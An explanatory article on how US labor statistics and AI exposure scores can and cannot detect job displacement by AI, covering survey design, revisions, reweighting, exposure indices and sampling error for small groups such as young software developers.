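# Measuring job displacement by AI when public belief and labor statistics diverge

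## What job displacement means and how jobs are counted

Many Americans believe that artificial intelligence (AI) is already eliminating office and professional jobs on a large scale. The main US labor statistics show no loss of that size. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell because people left the workforce, and that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month.

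The public belief and the unemployment rate conflict less than they seem to. If five million more people had been out of work and looking for it, unemployment would have been about 7%, so a rate of 4.0% is strong evidence against the sudden loss of millions of jobs. But losing 50,000 jobs in one occupation would move the national rate by only about 0.03 of a percentage point, so the rate is very weak evidence against a loss of that size. Claims about one profession, or about young people trying to enter it, can easily concern losses that small. Testing them requires a clear definition of displacement and more detailed data than the headline statistics.

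### Displacement and its neighbors

Displacement is a fall in the demand for people to do certain work because a technology does that work. It can happen through layoffs or through hires that employers never make. Identifying it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the technology. For example, if an occupation grows by 2% but would have grown by 5% had a technology not taken over some of its work, displacement has occurred. Job losses that occur because customers stopped buying what the occupation produces are not displacement.

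Layoffs are a poor measure of displacement. Companies lay people off when sales fall, when they hired too many people the year before, or when they move work abroad. A company that replaces retiring staff with software displaces workers without laying anyone off.

Tasks can change without displacement. A translator who used to write first drafts may now correct drafts from a machine, but if clients still want as many translators as before, demand for people has not fallen. Demand has fallen if each translator now handles twice as many pages and clients order no more pages than before. Pay can also drop while the number of jobs stays the same, for instance because a tool lets less experienced people do the work. The workers are worse off, but a count of jobs will not show it.

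Net job loss is jobs lost minus jobs gained, and AI also creates jobs. Rainey linked November's rise of 13,000 manufacturing jobs to the surge in AI investment. An economy can add jobs every month while one occupation loses most of its workers. Net losses can also come from a recession unrelated to AI.

### Stocks and flows

The number of people in an occupation is a stock. Hires add to it. Separations, meaning layoffs, dismissals, quits and retirements, reduce it:

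employment at the end of the year = employment at the start + hires − separations

If an occupation has 1,000,000 workers, and 200,000 are hired and 200,000 leave each year, its size stays constant. If employers then cut hiring by a quarter, to 150,000, and change nothing else, the occupation has 950,000 workers after one year, a 5% decline without any layoffs.

Employment also keeps falling without any further cut in hiring. If a fifth of the members still leave each year and hiring stays at 150,000, the occupation has 910,000 members after two years, 878,000 after three and about 832,000 after five. It settles at 750,000, when the number leaving each year equals the number hired. A one-time cut of a quarter in hiring eventually reduces employment by a quarter, but most of that decline comes years later. A small effect in an early estimate may therefore be the start of a larger one.

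In this example, the loss falls on the 50,000 people a year who would have been hired. Many are young. Some have never held a job, so statisticians can't list them as unemployed under a previous occupation. Some take other work, and others stay in school.

In the summer of 2026, US employers overall hired at a weak pace but laid off few workers. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026), a commentary from a center-right policy institute, put July's hiring rate at 3.2%, the month's hires as a share of employment. New claims for unemployment benefits were only 206,000 in the last week of August. Displacement through reduced hiring would produce this pattern, but so would employers' caution about the economy or a shrinking supply of workers, and these explanations cannot be distinguished using the totals alone.

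### What the monthly headlines measure

*The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), combines two surveys. The job count comes from the Current Employment Statistics (CES), for which BLS collects payroll figures from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies that together account for roughly 26% of all nonfarm payroll jobs. The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which covers about 60,000 households and records each worker's occupation and age.

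The employer survey does not record occupations. BLS classifies each workplace by its main activity, so a programmer at a bank counts toward employment in finance and one at a hospital counts toward health care. If these employers replaced all their programmers with equal numbers of other staff, the industry totals would not change. The totals can also change when the same work moves to an employer in another industry. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), gives the example of US manufacturers contracting out production work to staffing firms in the 1990s. The shift was large enough to affect whether production jobs in manufacturing appeared to rise or fall.

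Sampling error is a second limit. BLS treats a monthly change in payroll jobs as statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000. At the 90% confidence level BLS uses, November's loss of 6,000 is compatible with anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the gain of about 90,000 that analysts had expected. The imaginary occupation above loses about 4,000 jobs a month, well below the threshold for significance.

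Then come the revisions. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, explains how BLS builds the monthly estimate:

1. BLS takes the workplaces that responded both this month and last month and calculates their employment growth.
2. It applies that growth rate to the previous month's job total, industry by industry.
3. It adds a forecast for jobs at newly opened workplaces, net of closures, that the matched sample misses.
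4. It adjusts the result for seasonal patterns, and revises it in each of the next two months as late responses arrive.

In the year to March 2025, the forecast in the third step accounted for more than 70% of the private job growth that BLS first published. A new workplace cannot enter the sample until at least a year after its first hire, so if start-ups began to open with smaller staffs because AI tools do some of the work, the monthly figures would probably show the change late.

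Each year, in a correction called the benchmark revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) replaces its survey estimate for March with a near-complete count from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which is based on employers' unemployment insurance tax filings. In its *Employment Situation Summary* (2026) for January, BLS lowered the job count for March 2025 by 898,000 and cut job growth over 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Decker still regards the survey as highly accurate, and it is accurate as a measure of the level of employment. The error was only about half a percent of all jobs, but it was larger than the whole year's job growth.

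Revisions can be proportionally larger in the industries where people look for the effects of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) lowered the estimate of total employment by 0.4%, but lowered the estimate for professional and business services by 1.7%, or 380,000 jobs. Estimates can also be revised upward. The Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) for February reported that the information industry, which includes software publishers, film studios and newspapers, had been losing an average of 5,000 jobs a month, or about 60,000 over a year. The preliminary benchmark for March 2026 then raised the industry's job count by 87,000, as American Action Forum reported. If the final figure in February 2027 confirms that, the apparent loss was a measurement error.

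The household survey records occupations, but its sample is too small to track most of them closely from month to month. Even a change in total employment must reach about 650,000 people in a month to be statistically significant. An occupation with 1,000,000 workers makes up about 0.6% of employed Americans, so the sample includes only a few hundred of them, and far fewer in any one age group. The survey also has no data for October 2025 because the government shutdown prevented collection.

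Neither survey includes a question on whether AI ended a job. BLS divides unemployed people into those who lost a job or finished a temporary one, those who left a job, those returning to the workforce and those entering it for the first time. A worker who lost a job to an AI system therefore falls into the same group as one whose employer went bankrupt.

Adding a survey question about the causes of layoffs would be of limited help. BLS used to ask employers why they had carried out mass layoffs. From 2004 through 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to work moving abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service. Later research linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year in the same period. The figures differ partly because BLS asked only about layoffs that led to at least 50 benefit claims. They also differ because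 a manager knows that the company moved a production line, but may see only weak sales when a competitor's imports take its customers. Similarly, a firm that never adopts AI could lose business to one that does, and its manager may see only weak sales.

### The gap between the two surveys, June 2025 to June 2026

Over these twelve months, the employer survey showed 506,000 more jobs, while the household survey showed over a million fewer people employed. American Action Forum's *The Household Survey Story of Employment* (2026) presented the figures as two diverging accounts of the labor market and mentioned statistical anomalies only in passing. A reader could easily have mistaken the household figure for evidence of mass displacement that the employer survey had missed.

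Most of the gap comes from a change in the household survey's weights. Each person in the sample stands for a few thousand others, and statisticians set the weights so that the sample matches Census Bureau estimates of the population by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began using new estimates in January 2026 and did not revise earlier months. *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (BLS, 2026) reports December 2025 employment under both sets of weights. From the same survey answers, the old weights gave 163,720,000 employed people and the new weights gave 162,288,000, a difference of 1,432,000.

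The estimated adult population fell by only 231,000, but that net change combined 1,540,000 fewer men, mostly aged 25 to 54, with 1,309,000 more women, particularly those 65 and over. About 84% of people aged 25 to 54 work or look for work, compared with about 19% of those 65 and over, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026). Replacing people in their prime working years with people of retirement age lowers measured employment, though it left the unemployment rate unchanged.

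The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) advises readers to subtract the effect of the reweighting from any comparison across January 2026. *The Employment Situation* (2026) for June shows that household employment fell by 1,063,000 over the year, from 163,327,000 to 162,264,000. Without the reweighting, it rose by about 369,000. This adjustment shrinks the gap between the two surveys from nearly 1.6 million to about 137,000, well within the household survey's margin of error.

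The subtraction is approximate because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measured the effect for December 2025, and the old weights may have been off by a different amount in June. In its *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*, BLS spreads the correction back to April 2020, but has to assume the shift in the population's makeup applied equally to every month.

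News reports repeatedly include the shift caused by the reweighting in their figures for employment and the labor force. Burns (2026) reported in May that household employment had declined by 1.37 million since the start of the year, which is almost exactly the size of that shift. Rainey reported that the labor force fell by 1 million in the year to November, but removing the effect of the reweighting turns that fall into a rise of about 400,000.

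Some of the weakness in the 2026 household data came from people's answers. The St. Louis Fed attributed 43% of the fall in labor force participation between December and June to the reweighting, 16% to an aging population and 41% to lower participation within age groups. Nearly all of the decline within age groups occurred in June. Participation then recovered from 61.5% in June to 61.9% in October, which suggests the June drop was partly noise.

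The surveys can also diverge because they cover different workers and count them differently. The household survey includes farm workers, people who work for private households and the unincorporated self-employed, and it counts each person once. The employer survey excludes those groups and counts jobs, so a person on two payrolls appears twice. An office worker who loses a job and turns freelance reduces the payroll count but leaves household employment unchanged. A freelance illustrator who loses clients to an image generator was never on a payroll, so the payroll count does not change. To make comparison easier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012) describes an adjusted household series that removes most of the workers the employer survey excludes and adds second jobs.

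### The main sources

Beech (2026) concludes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the US labor market. The sources that come closest to recording a cause rely on the employer's account, and the sources with the widest coverage don't record workers' occupations.

| Source | Who or what it counts | Occupation detail | Delay | Cause of job loss |
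|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | People in about 60,000 households, including the self-employed | Yes, from a small sample | About 3 weeks | No, only the type of unemployment |
| Current Employment Statistics (CES) | Payroll jobs at about 119,000 employers | No | About 3 weeks, then revisions | No |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) | Nearly all payroll jobs, from unemployment insurance tax filings | No | About 5 months | No |
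| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Jobs, hires and separations, from state wage records | No | 4 to 6 months | No |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Payroll jobs and pay at hundreds of thousands of employers | Yes, in detail | Yearly, with three years of responses in each estimate | No |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs at a sample of employers | No | Just over a month | No, but it separates layoffs from quits |
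| Unemployment insurance claims | People who file for benefits | Little | About a week | No |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Businesses and their use of AI | No | New survey round every two weeks | Partly: employers report whether AI raised or lowered their headcount |
| Private payroll records | Employees of a payroll company's clients | Often, from job titles | Weeks | No |
| Online job postings | Advertised openings, whether or not anyone fills them | Yes, from job titles | About a day | No |
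| Layoff announcements | Jobs that employers say they will cut | Sometimes | None | Yes, in the employer's own account |

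## Stating a displacement claim and choosing the exposed workers

None of these sources can confirm or refute the slogan "AI is wiping out entry-level office jobs" because it doesn't specify whose jobs are meant, what would count as wiping them out, or when the losses began. Almost any figure can therefore seem to support it. A claim becomes testable once it specifies the workers, the outcome, the start date, the comparison group, and the size of the change.

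### The five parts of a claim

"Entry-level" can refer to age, experience or a junior job title. A 45-year-old who retrains as a bookkeeper is new to the occupation but would not appear in a study of workers under 26. "Office jobs" might mean only clerks and receptionists, or everyone who works at a desk, including junior lawyers and programmers.

The outcome could be employment, hires, separations, hours or pay, and these can move differently. If an employer cuts its clerks' week from 40 hours to 36, it uses 10% less labor but employs the same number of people. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. Unemployment can miss young people who never get a first job, so the researchers also tracked how often people aged 22 to 25 started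 new jobs.

Many studies use November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as their start date. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that conditions in exposed occupations were already worsening by then. Comparing 2021 with 2025 would wrongly attribute that earlier decline to chatbots. A claim about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, needs a later start date. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, only in 2025.

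The comparison group serves as an estimate of what would have happened to exposed workers without AI. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no measured exposure, such as cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. Before ChatGPT, the exposed group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of its members had graduate degrees, against 4.5% of the unexposed group. Anything else that affects the two groups differently can therefore look like an effect of AI. In 2020, for example, the pandemic raised unemployment much more among the unexposed. Comparing young programmers with older ones would remove some of these differences, but it would miss any harm that AI did to both.

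Finally, the claim should specify how large the job loss is. "Wiping out" suggests the loss of most jobs in a group, while a 5% decline would be serious but far smaller. The size also determines whether a given study can test the claim. Anthropic estimated that its comparison could detect an extra rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among exposed workers. It would detect a doubling from 3% to 6%, but probably not a rise from 3% to 3.5%.

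One testable version of the slogan is that since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of US occupations has fallen by at least 10% relative to employment of people the same age in the least exposed fifth. Even if data supported this claim, they would not establish that AI caused the decline. Goldschlag points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that other factors could explain a decline in an exposed occupation.

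The sentence also depends heavily on the phrase "most exposed". Someone has to decide which occupations those are.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, or how much of it people have been observed doing with AI. Adoption is when a worker or firm actually uses AI. Both differ from displacement, which is a fall in demand for people's work.

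Exposure to AI, use of AI and job loss can each occur without the others. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes in a review of recent studies that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. A software team may use AI all day while its employer keeps hiring. A copywriter who has never used a chatbot can lose work because clients use one. Public debate often fails to distinguish between them. Michelle Yin, an economist who studies exposure scores, lists three separate questions in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*: whether AI can replicate most tasks, whether productivity will rise, and whether jobs will disappear.

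It is difficult to identify affected workers by AI adoption because adoption is hard to measure consistently. The share of US firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, according to Goldschlag. The main household and occupational surveys have no question about AI use, but they do record occupations, so researchers usually give each occupation an exposure score and compare workers with high and low scores.

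### The 2023 exposure scores

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led by OpenAI. It starts from O*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering quality. They sorted tasks into three classes:

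- E0, no exposure: the model would not save that much time, or would make the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2, exposure through further software: a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of it could.

The main score gives a task 0 if it is in E0, 1 if it is in E1 and one half if it is in E2. The lower weight reflects the extra investment that the software would require. An occupation's score is the sum of its task scores, each multiplied by that task's share of the job:

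exposure = (share in E1 × 1) + (share in E2 × 0.5) + (share in E0 × 0)

Suppose 0.4 of an occupation's work is directly exposed, 0.3 is exposed only with further software, and 0.3 is unexposed. If the work that needs further software gets a weight of one half, the occupation's score is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.55. That software may not exist yet, and a weight of zero would lower the score to 0.40, while full weight would raise it to 0.70. Researchers often call an occupation "exposed" if it scores above 0.5, which this one does only if the weight is greater than one third.

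The same choice changes the estimate for the whole US workforce. By the human raters' labels, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed when only the chatbot counted, about 19% when further software counted at half weight, and up to 49% when it counted in full.

Calculating the share of an occupation's work that is exposed also requires choosing how to weight its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O*NET lists as core to an occupation twice the weight of supplementary ones, which is a poor guide to how long each task takes. They found fairly high exposure for barbers. Later studies weight tasks by estimated working time instead.

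The ratings are uncertain. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues described the 50% threshold as somewhat arbitrary. They also had GPT-4 rate the tasks, and it chose the same class as the human raters about 66% of the time. Scores averaged over an occupation agreed more closely, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

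### Anthropic's observed exposure

Anthropic's researchers wanted to know which of the tasks that AI could speed up people were already doing with it. They matched Claude conversations to O*NET tasks and added traffic from the company's application programming interface (API), which lets other firms build Claude into their own software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write out the resulting formula. A task scores zero unless it meets two conditions:

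1. The data contain at least 100 work-related uses of it.
2. Its 2023 score is 0.5 or 1.

A task that meets both receives

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of use

where automated use means handing the task to Claude with little further input. All API traffic counts as automated. A task that people do only in back-and-forth collaboration with Claude scores 0.5, and one they fully delegate scores 1. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by estimated working time.

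Suppose people often use Claude for the imaginary occupation's directly exposed tasks, half of that use is automated, and no other task reaches 100 uses. Each directly exposed task then scores 0.75, and the occupation scores 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, compared with 0.55 on the 2023 measure.

The gap between theoretical and observed exposure can be large. For computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Authorizing drug refills has the maximum theoretical exposure score of 1 in the 2023 data, yet Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it. Laws, missing software and the need for human checks can keep a feasible task out of the usage data.

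The second condition makes the new measure depend on the old one. If people began using Claude for the 30% of the imaginary job that raters had called unexposed in 2023, the occupation's score would not change. The condition left out little of the Claude use in Anthropic's data, because tasks with a 2023 score of zero accounted for only 3% of it, but it could leave out more as AI becomes able to do more. Because the two measures overlap, agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) gives the same caution about its own comparison of exposure measures.

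Observed exposure probably understates what AI can do. About 9,700 Claude users surveyed for Anthropic's June *Economic Index* report (2026) said AI could do a larger share of their work than the measure for their occupation implied. But these were regular users, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment.

### How design choices change who counts as exposed

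Mouchel and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a new index to see how much the answer depends on the method. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. They kept the same classes as in 2023 but told the models to assume a 2026 system that can browse the web, fill in forms and edit documents and spreadsheets.

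Each model rated every task twice. In one run it saw only the task and the occupation. In the other it also received news and research passages about AI, survey data on working conditions in the occupation, and an instruction to split the task into steps and judge it by the step that takes most of the time. The researchers then combined the seven ratings in two ways, as a simple average and with weights chosen to match Anthropic's usage data.

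With simple averaging, the added context reduced the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The count using the 2023 scores was 36.2 million. All these counts use employment in May 2021.

The weight on tasks that need further software mattered even more. The table shows millions of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. Both versions of the new index include the added context, and the half weight also applies to tasks that need image or video analysis.

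| Weight on tasks needing further software | 2023 scores | New index, simple average | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 scores, the number of exposed workers grows more than thirteenfold as the weight goes from 0 to 1. The number varies less under the new index, because its models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the further-software classes, against 41% in the 2023 data. So the new index gives a higher number than the 2023 scores at low weights and a lower one at high weights. The right weight depends on whether the user wants to describe what AI can do now or what it could do after further investment, so, as Mouchel and colleagues argue, no evidence about AI can settle it.

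Scores for individual occupations changed a lot. With the half weight and the fit to Claude use, the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. A study comparing exposed with unexposed workers could place pediatricians near the middle of the range or at the bottom, depending on the index.

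Fitting the index to Claude use biases it toward low ratings. About 92% of tasks show no qualifying use, so the best fit gives more weight to whichever model produces the lowest ratings, and one low-rating model received half of the total weight. The fitted index assigned no exposure to 24% of the tasks that people were doing with Claude, compared with 12% for the simple average. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the simple average for describing what AI can do, but they had no independent human check of the ratings, and the models that produced them were much smaller than the frontier systems whose abilities the ratings describe.

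### When exposure is read as a forecast

An occupation with a score of 0.55 will not necessarily lose 55% of its jobs, or any jobs at all. In the imaginary occupation, halving the time for the directly exposed 40% of the work saves 20% of all working time. With the same score, employers would need 20% fewer people if customers wanted no more output than before, but as many people as before if lower prices led customers to buy 25% more. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when or whether firms would adopt the technology, and their definition of exposure covers tools that help workers as well as tools that replace them.

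The 2023 scores are a poor guide to which feasible tasks people do with AI. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that the 2023 data rate as feasible and tested whether higher scores went with recorded Claude use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 2023 scores reached 0.54, while versions of the new index reached 0.64 to 0.67.

Anthropic's researchers point to a well-known measure that used the content of work to class about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth, which is another reason to be cautious about forecasting job losses this way.

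Anthropic found that occupations with higher observed exposure have weaker projected growth. For every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less growth from 2024 to 2034. Because this compares the score with a forecast, it does not show that the score predicts actual job losses. Anthropic also notes that past government projections added little to a simple extrapolation of trends.

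### When old scores describe new systems

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that the 2023 scores describe what a language model could do in early 2023, and that other researchers often overlook this limitation when they reuse them. The raters had in mind a chatbot from the GPT-3.5 generation. Researchers still rely on the scores in 2026, including Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in their study of payroll records.

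Outdated scores can make a real effect look smaller. Suppose AI has cut employment by 10% in truly exposed occupations and not at all elsewhere, and the old scores misclassify a fifth of each group. Employment then falls by 8% in the supposedly exposed group and by 2% in the comparison group, so the estimated difference is 6 percentage points instead of 10. An advantage of old scores is that later changes in employment cannot have influenced them, as they could have influenced usage data collected in 2025 or 2026.

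If a newer model redoes the ratings, the results depend on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models apply the 2023 classes to identical tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. When they used the ratings to estimate effects on individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest.

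Some exposure scores are more stable. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether an AI system could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It finds correlations of about 0.97 between the occupation scores of different models, though one of its three models gave higher scores overall. That difference would hardly affect a study that compares the top fifth of occupations with the bottom fifth, but it would change a count of workers in occupations that score above a fixed threshold.

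### When one platform stands for all AI use

Records from one company's chatbot cover only that company's customers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% of business use through the API, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Low use in an occupation may mean that AI is of little help there, or that its workers use another product or have no access to AI.

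Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of conversation data matters by rebuilding Anthropic's measure with data from different products and dates. For each version, they ran the same analysis of employment from 2015 to 2024, with the same workers and jobs. With the earliest data from consumer Claude, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the latest data, the fall was 0.22 points. With data from business customers, the estimate was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

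Weighting each occupation by its share of the workforce instead of its share of conversations shrank the estimate based on Anthropic's measure by 93%, making it statistically indistinguishable from zero. An estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, shrank by 42% and remained significant. The reweighting also moved customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of the ranking, replacing statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. It favors large occupations, though an occupation's size doesn't indicate how well AI can do its work.

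Another weakness of usage data as evidence of displacement is that they record people who work with AI. If an employer replaces a clerk with an automated system from another vendor, the clerk's tasks may never appear in Claude's records. Yin and Ogut conclude that such data are a more direct measure of help for current users than of worker replacement.

Repeating a study with several exposure measures helps show whether its result depends on the choice of measure. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) used five measures from four research papers and found similar results with each. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the measures share the same task descriptions or ratings. A decline that appears with only one measure may result from how its designers sorted the occupations.

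## What household and occupational surveys can detect

Testing a claim about young workers in exposed occupations requires data on both age and occupation. The Current Population Survey (CPS), a household survey, collects both, but its sample is small. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) program estimates employment in detailed occupations more precisely but does not collect workers' ages.

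### How the CPS samples and codes workers

The Census Bureau, which conducts the survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), selects addresses and interviews whoever lives there. As BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains, a household takes part for four months, drops out for eight, and returns for four more. Each month's sample contains eight panels at different points in this cycle, so three-quarters of the households are also in the next month's sample, and half are in the sample again a year later. This overlap makes estimates of change more precise than two separate samples would. But the survey follows addresses, so a young worker who moves to another city, or back in with parents after losing a job, leaves the sample.

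Interviewers ask about each employed person's employer, kind of work and main duties, and one member of the household often answers for the others. Census Bureau coders use the description to assign the main job one of several hundred occupation codes. In consecutive months, the interviewer checks whether the earlier description is still accurate, which prevents accidental changes of code. After the eight-month break, the interviewer asks the full questions again, and a slightly different description can put the same job under a different code.

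### How many young software developers the survey interviews

BLS's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* reports 2,077,000 software developers in 2024, including 129,000 aged 20 to 24 and 742,000 aged 25 to 34. Most developers under 25 are probably at least 22, and 25-year-olds probably make up slightly less than a tenth of the 25-to-34 group. That suggests 150,000 to 200,000 developers aged 22 to 25. The calculation below uses 180,000.

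1. About 68% of the 60,000 households in the sample responded in the year before November 2025, or roughly 41,000 a month.
2. With about two people aged 16 or over in each household, the survey covers some 82,000 people.
3. The population aged 16 and over was 268.6 million in 2024, according to BLS's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, so each person in the sample stands for about 3,300.
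4. Dividing 180,000 by 3,300 gives about 55.

The CPS has data on only about 55 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month. If that number varied purely by chance, its standard error would be the square root of 55, or about 7 people (13%). The 90% confidence interval for the total number of developers in this age group would run from about 140,000 to 220,000.

BLS's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives a more exact formula:

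standard error = √[(α + βN) × (x − x²/N)]

Here x is the estimated number of people, N is the population aged 16 and over, and α and β are constants that BLS fits for each type of estimate. With the constants from BLS's worked example for unemployed men, the standard error for an estimate of 180,000 people is about 25,000, or 14%, which is close to the result of the simple calculation. The constants reflect survey conditions in 2015, when more households responded, so the error is probably larger today.

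A change over time is harder to measure than a level because the estimates for both dates contain error. If the samples in two months a year apart were independent, the estimated number of young developers would have to fall by about 31% for the change to be statistically significant. The threshold is somewhat lower in practice because some households appear in both samples.

Annual averages are more precise, but by less than twelve separate samples would be, because many households are interviewed in more than one month. A calendar year includes 27 panels of households and a single month includes eight, so a year covers about 3.4 times as many households. This reduces the standard error for young developers to about 7% at best. A fall between two years would then need to be around 17% to be detectable, or somewhat less because some households are sampled in both years. A 10% fall, the size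 in the testable claim about entry-level jobs, would probably not be detectable in the CPS if it occurred among young software developers alone. Researchers can detect smaller effects by pooling many exposed occupations, but the pooled estimate averages the occupations that AI has affected with those it has not.

Unemployment rates for such small groups are very unstable. With 55 people in the sample, one more person out of work raises the rate by almost two percentage points. BLS generally does not publish a monthly rate for a group of 75,000 people or fewer, which corresponds to about 23 people in the sample. Young developers exceed that threshold, but the sample still includes far too few of them to track their unemployment rate from month to month.

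Studies that select a narrow age band may also misclassify some respondents. Since January 2011, the Census Bureau has altered some ages in the public data files to protect respondents' privacy, so a file may list a 25-year-old as 26. BLS says the resulting differences from the published figures should be well within sampling error, but that error is large for a group as small as young developers.

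### Falling response and the missing October

The sample has been shrinking because fewer households respond. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, report that the response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020 and below 70% in 2024. They cite research suggesting that an unemployment rate averaged over two months is now only as precise as a single month's rate was when more than 90% of households responded.

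The 2025 government shutdown, which left the survey without data for October, made this worse. In November, a quarter of the households were new to the survey, twice the usual share, and the Census Bureau had not sent them introductory letters. The response rate fell to 64.0%, the lowest on record. A change in the national unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September, partly because the comparison now spanned two months.

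By February 2026, the overall response rate had returned to its earlier downward trend. But Miller and Pitts found that households that had joined before the shutdown were responding at unusually high rates, while those that joined afterward were mostly responding below trend. The earlier group will have left the sample by January 2027. If newer households keep responding at low rates, the overall rate will fall faster than before.

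Nonresponse can also bias the results. Miller and Pitts cite an earlier finding that people who were unemployed or outside the labor force were more likely to miss later interviews. This would make measured unemployment too low. It would affect a comparison of exposed and unexposed workers only if this nonresponse were more common in one group, which could happen if displaced young workers move more often.

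Because household data for October 2025 are missing, BLS has no household estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, and its averages for 2025 cover eleven months. Nobody can calculate a 12-month change for October 2025 or October 2026. Studies that follow people from one month to the next, for example to see how often young workers start jobs, lose both the September–October and October–November comparisons.

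### Measuring change across all occupations

Instead of following one occupation, a researcher can measure how much the whole mix of occupations has changed. The dissimilarity index does this by comparing each occupation's share of employment at two dates:

index = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in occupational shares

Suppose an economy has only three occupations.

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share at the end | Absolute change |
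|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Programmers | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

The absolute changes add up to 10 percentage points, so the index is 5, meaning 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The formula halves the sum because a worker who moves from clerking to nursing lowers one share and raises another, and would otherwise count twice.

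In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, released a study by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues that applied this index to CPS data (Datamation, *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, 2025). The researchers compared the 33 months after the launch of ChatGPT with the periods after computers and the internet began to spread. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, their article for Brookings, reports that the mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. According to a summary of the study by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, the mix shifted by about 7 percentage points in the six years from 1996, and the recent shift was about one point higher.

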